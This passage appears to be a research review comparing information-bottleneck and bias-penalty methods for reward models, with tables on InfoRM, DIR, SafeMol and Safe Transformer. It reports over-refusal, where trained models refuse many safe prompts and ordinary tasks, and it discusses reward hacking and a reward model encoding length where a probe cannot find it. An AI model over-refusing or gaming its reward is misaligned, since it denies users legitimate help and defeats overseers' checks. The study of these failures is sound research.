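The 2025 paper tested InfoRM with four language models and a harder mix of prompts. The 2024 training used two helpful prompts for every harmlessness prompt. The new tests used equal numbers, which made the mix harder because harmlessness prompts produce more reward hacking. The table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won and lost, and the rest were ties.

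| Language model | InfoRM, helpful prompts | InfoRM, harmlessness prompts | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 – 9.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 | 42.8 – 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 – 9.1 | 37.6 – 32.9 | 45.2 – 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 – 14.7 | 29.7 – 37.8 | 33.9 – 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 – 12.1 | 25.1 – 27.3 | 42.1 – 18.8 |

InfoRM won clearly on helpful prompts. On harmlessness prompts, it had a small lead for two models and lost more comparisons than it won for the other two. Results on a separate safety data set, PKU-SafeRLHF, followed the same pattern. InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty by a wide margin everywhere, so the bottleneck helps, but on safety prompts the chatbot still needed to be restrained during training. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on those prompts. Adding the distance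 penalty gave InfoRM the lead with all four models.

These win rates don't show whether the bottleneck kept information about harm. Miao and colleagues give examples in which it reduced refusals of innocent requests. This could happen because the reward model dropped a misleading cue, such as an alarming word in a harmless question, or because it became less sensitive to harm in general. Distinguishing the two would require measuring responses to harmful and innocent requests separately.

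### Penalising a named bias

Li and colleagues object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because nothing in the objective refers to one. Their method, DIR, names the unwanted attribute and penalises information about it. Let b be the attribute, such as whether the preferred response is the longer one. The objective is to maximise

I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ I(prediction; b).

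It has no term for I(X;Z), so the reward model can store any amount of other information for free.

Neither mutual information is easy to compute, so DIR uses two bounds. The Barber–Agakov bound, the same kind of bound as the target term in the variational bottleneck, replaces the first term with the ordinary preference loss. For the second term, DIR looks one step earlier, at the reward model's last hidden states H. The prediction is computed from H, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about b than H does. A small classifier q then estimates b from H, and the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, CLUB, is

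average of log q(b|H) over true pairings − average of log q(b|H) over mismatched pairings.

A mismatched pair combines the hidden states of one example with the attribute of another. If H reveals the attribute, the classifier predicts true attributes much better than mismatched ones.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the classifier q so that it predicts b from H as well as possible.
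2. Update the reward model to lower the preference loss plus λ times the CLUB estimate.

Li and colleagues apply the classifier to the difference between the two responses' hidden states. They have it predict only which response is longer, because the exact number of tokens would be too hard to predict from H.

If the classifier predicts a fair binary attribute correctly 90% of the time, with well-calibrated probabilities, and uses all the information H contains about it, the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. CLUB gives 1.27 bits, which is more than the attribute's entropy of 1 bit. A loose bound still pushes training in the right direction, so a bad classifier is the greater danger. A classifier that always answers 50% gives an estimate of zero however much H reveals about the attribute, and CLUB is then not an upper bound. The reward model could learn to encode length in a form this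 small classifier can't detect instead of removing it, as happened with race and gender in Xu and colleagues' test. Training a new, more powerful classifier on the finished reward model would test for this.

### Length, format and flattery

Li and colleagues measured the correlation between a response's length and its score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The correlation fell modestly, from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR, which had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since a longer response can also be a better one.

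Chatbots trained with DIR's rewards wrote shorter responses, averaging 679 tokens versus 754 for the baseline. Another language model rated their responses better in 54.3% of comparisons. Across nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy was 66.2% with DIR and 62.8% with both the baseline and InfoRM. About three quarters of DIR's gain over the baseline came from one quiz benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. On a reading test, accuracy fell from 67% to 62%.

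On the data with planted formatting, DIR reduced the preference for bold responses from 89% to 51% and for lists from 92.5% to 52%, close to the ideal of 50%. Removing the planted examples reduced the bias equally well but lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models. DIR scored 6.5 to 8.7 points higher than ordinary training in three of RewardBench's four categories and 5.3 points lower in the fourth.

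The flattery test is the most informative because it includes InfoRM. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to part of the training data, placing it on the preferred response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair and measured how often each reward model still chose the better one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of training data contaminated | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
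|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| 40% | 82.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

InfoRM was trained without information about which phrase to ignore, yet it achieved at least two thirds of DIR's improvement, and more than DIR at the lowest level of contamination. The objection to general compression is therefore right that it offers no guarantee, but overstates the practical difference, at least for this cue. Compression probably worked because the phrase predicted the label correctly only 70% of the time, and only in part of the data, so it improved prediction little relative to the information needed to encode it. A bias that predicted the label better would be more likely to survive in InfoRM, while DIR would still penalise it.

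If a harmful request appears in a small part of the data and annotators handle it inconsistently, compression may remove it for the same reason it may remove the flattering phrase. DIR carries less of this risk because it penalises only the attributes its designers name. In a test with both length and flattery in the training data, penalising length alone raised accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions from 84.5% to 89.1%.

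But removing a named bias can also remove useful information correlated with it. If careful warnings make safe responses longer, for example, a reward model with no information about length has lost a little information about safety. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench questions from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easiest, where superficial cues often point to the right answer. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly. Accuracy on the safety questions was about 95% at both settings.

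### Safety features on either side of the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026), Liu and Shukla examined what a bottleneck does inside a reward model trained on safety preferences. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so that researchers can try to identify what each feature represents. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had already used this method to interpret reward models. Liu and Shukla trained autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck and tracked which features survived at different compression strengths.

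The spurious features disappeared, but the safety-relevant ones also weakened. On RewardBench, ordinary reward models scored higher on average than the best bottleneck setting. Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces specialised safety auditors that are worse at modelling general preferences.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring I(Z;S), and it supports the concern that the same pressure acts on both useful and useless features. However, a weaker feature in a sparse autoencoder doesn't prove that information was lost. The compressed code might still contain the property in a form that the autoencoder splits across several features or fails to find.

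The benchmark result conflicts with the finding of Miao and colleagues that InfoRM scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than ordinary reward models on RewardBench. The choice of target may explain much of the difference. Miao and colleagues trained on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Liu and Shukla used safety-oriented data. An ordinary reward model trained on safety labels can keep the general knowledge of the language model it started from. A bottleneck trained on the same labels is pushed to discard whatever they don't require, including much of what makes an answer to a mathematics question good. This explanation fits the theory, but testing it would require training both kinds of reward model on both kinds of data.

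Representations of sound and harmful responses can also move closer together without any bottleneck. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on a narrow set of preferences reduced the angle between them from 27.6° to 3.5°. This happened whether the new preferences favoured harm or mere politeness. The contraction occurred at the single token whose coordinates are weighted and summed to give the reward, so the scores also moved closer together. Averaged over all positions, the angle shrank by at most 8.5°. As with the saturated tanh units, the contraction need not destroy information, but it matters for a reward model because small score differences do little to train the chatbot to prefer the sound response.

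### Putting the hazard in the objective

Other systems explicitly train the network to represent a labelled safety hazard, which favours keeping information about that hazard in the code, whatever the original target is. The two examples below are not reward models, so their results can't be compared directly with InfoRM's or DIR's.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMol*, worked with models that answer chemistry questions about a molecule, described in text or also drawn as a graph of atoms and bonds. They named two variables: whether the molecule is hazardous, and whether the user wants practical instructions for a procedure. Keeping these separate matters because a student may have a legitimate question about a hazardous molecule. The objective is to maximise

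I(Z;Y_r) + λ₁ I(Z;Y_h) + λ₂ I(Z;Y_o) − λ₃ D²,

where Y_r is the desired response, Y_h the hazard label and Y_o the label for practical instructions. D measures how much the codes for graphs differ, as a group, from the codes for text. In training, cross-entropy losses replace the three mutual informations. Although Wang and colleagues describe the objective as inspired by the information bottleneck, it has no I(X;Z) term, so it doesn't penalise storage in general.

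The data set has 3,702 examples covering 618 hazardous molecules, with 322 examples held back for testing. The table shows percentages for two chemistry models before and after training.

| Model and input | Attempted a harmful request | Gave a usable hazardous procedure | Refused an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Mol, text only | 50 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0 → 15.6 |
| Omni-Mol, text and graph | 92 → 2 | 66 → 0 | 0 → 10.7 |
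| ReactXT, text only | 83 → 9 | 27 → 6 | 0.8 → 37.7 |
| ReactXT, text and graph | 46 → 12 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 35.3 |

For Omni-Mol, the separate labels seem to have worked as intended. It refused only 1% of legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, down from 2% with text and 5% with graphs, but it refused more of its ordinary tasks. ReactXT lost much more, refusing over a third of ordinary tasks, and its remaining output also got worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hazard terms, because the training also included examples of refusals.

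Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, made the safety variable a visible part of the network. They inserted a module halfway through a language model with 1 billion parameters. An encoder in the module reads the whole prompt and outputs a safety bit, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, together with some unlabelled bits. The later layers receive the resulting code. Training has two stages:

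1. The encoder learns to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, while a penalty pushes the unlabelled bits towards random values.
2. The later layers learn from pairs of examples with the same prompt, where a safety bit of 1 comes with a helpful answer and a safety bit of 0 comes with a refusal.

During the second stage and in use, the system draws the unlabelled bits at random, independently of the prompt, so they carry no information about it, although Feng and colleagues describe them as carrying its meaning. The safety bit is the only part of the code that depends on the prompt, and the later layers must get everything else they need from the ordinary internal states. The module is therefore a one-bit channel alongside those states, not a bottleneck that all information must pass through.

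The safety bit controls the model's behaviour. On XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, setting the bit to 0 by hand made the model refuse everything. Setting it to 1 roughly restored the original behaviour, with the model answering 95% of safe prompts helpfully and refusing 39% of unsafe ones.

When the encoder set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only 33% of safe ones. The original model refused 42% of unsafe prompts and answered 95% of safe ones. If we treat every response as either an answer or a refusal, the new model's responses carry 0.16 bits of information about whether an XSTest prompt is safe, and the original's carry 0.15, out of a possible 0.99. On this test, the system mostly became more likely to refuse rather than better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. In separate tests, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers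 succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but a strong tendency to refuse would also help to keep that rate low.

Naming a variable after a concept doesn't ensure that it measures that concept. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* proposes reward models that compute their score from human-readable concepts, and chooses which concept labels to collect by how much information each is expected to add. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim?* examines an existing reward model with 19 named components, including honesty and safety. On two structured test sets, 17 or 18 of the components predicted human judgements better than chance, but only one did on more natural preference data. A component called "safety" therefore needs testing on the kind of data it will be used on.

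### Comparisons that are missing

None of these results comes from testing a type of hazard that the labels left out. SafeMol's test examples come from the same benchmark as its training examples, and Safe Transformer's encoder learned from prompts already marked safe or unsafe. InfoRM's tests on PKU-SafeRLHF used prompts from outside its training data, but that data included many harmful requests. In those tests, GPT-4 compared whole responses instead of checking for a particular hazard.

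A direct test would remove every example of one hazard, such as fraud, from the preference data. Researchers would train an ordinary reward model, InfoRM, DIR and a version with a labelled harm variable, all starting from the same language model. Probes could measure how much information about fraud each representation contained, and matched pairs of fraudulent and honest responses could show whether that information affected the scores. If fraud no longer affected the labels, an optimal bottleneck would discard information about it. DIR would have no reason to remove that information unless it correlated with a penalised attribute. The labelled variable would help only if the network generalised to fraud from the hazards in its training data.

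The effect of compression strength on harm should also be measured separately, because an average over RewardBench or a win rate can rise while accuracy on a rare hazard falls, as in the example where detecting harm added only 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy. Another useful experiment would be to add a labelled harm term to InfoRM's loss and vary its weight, to see whether the bottleneck then removes the flattering phrase but keeps the hazard.
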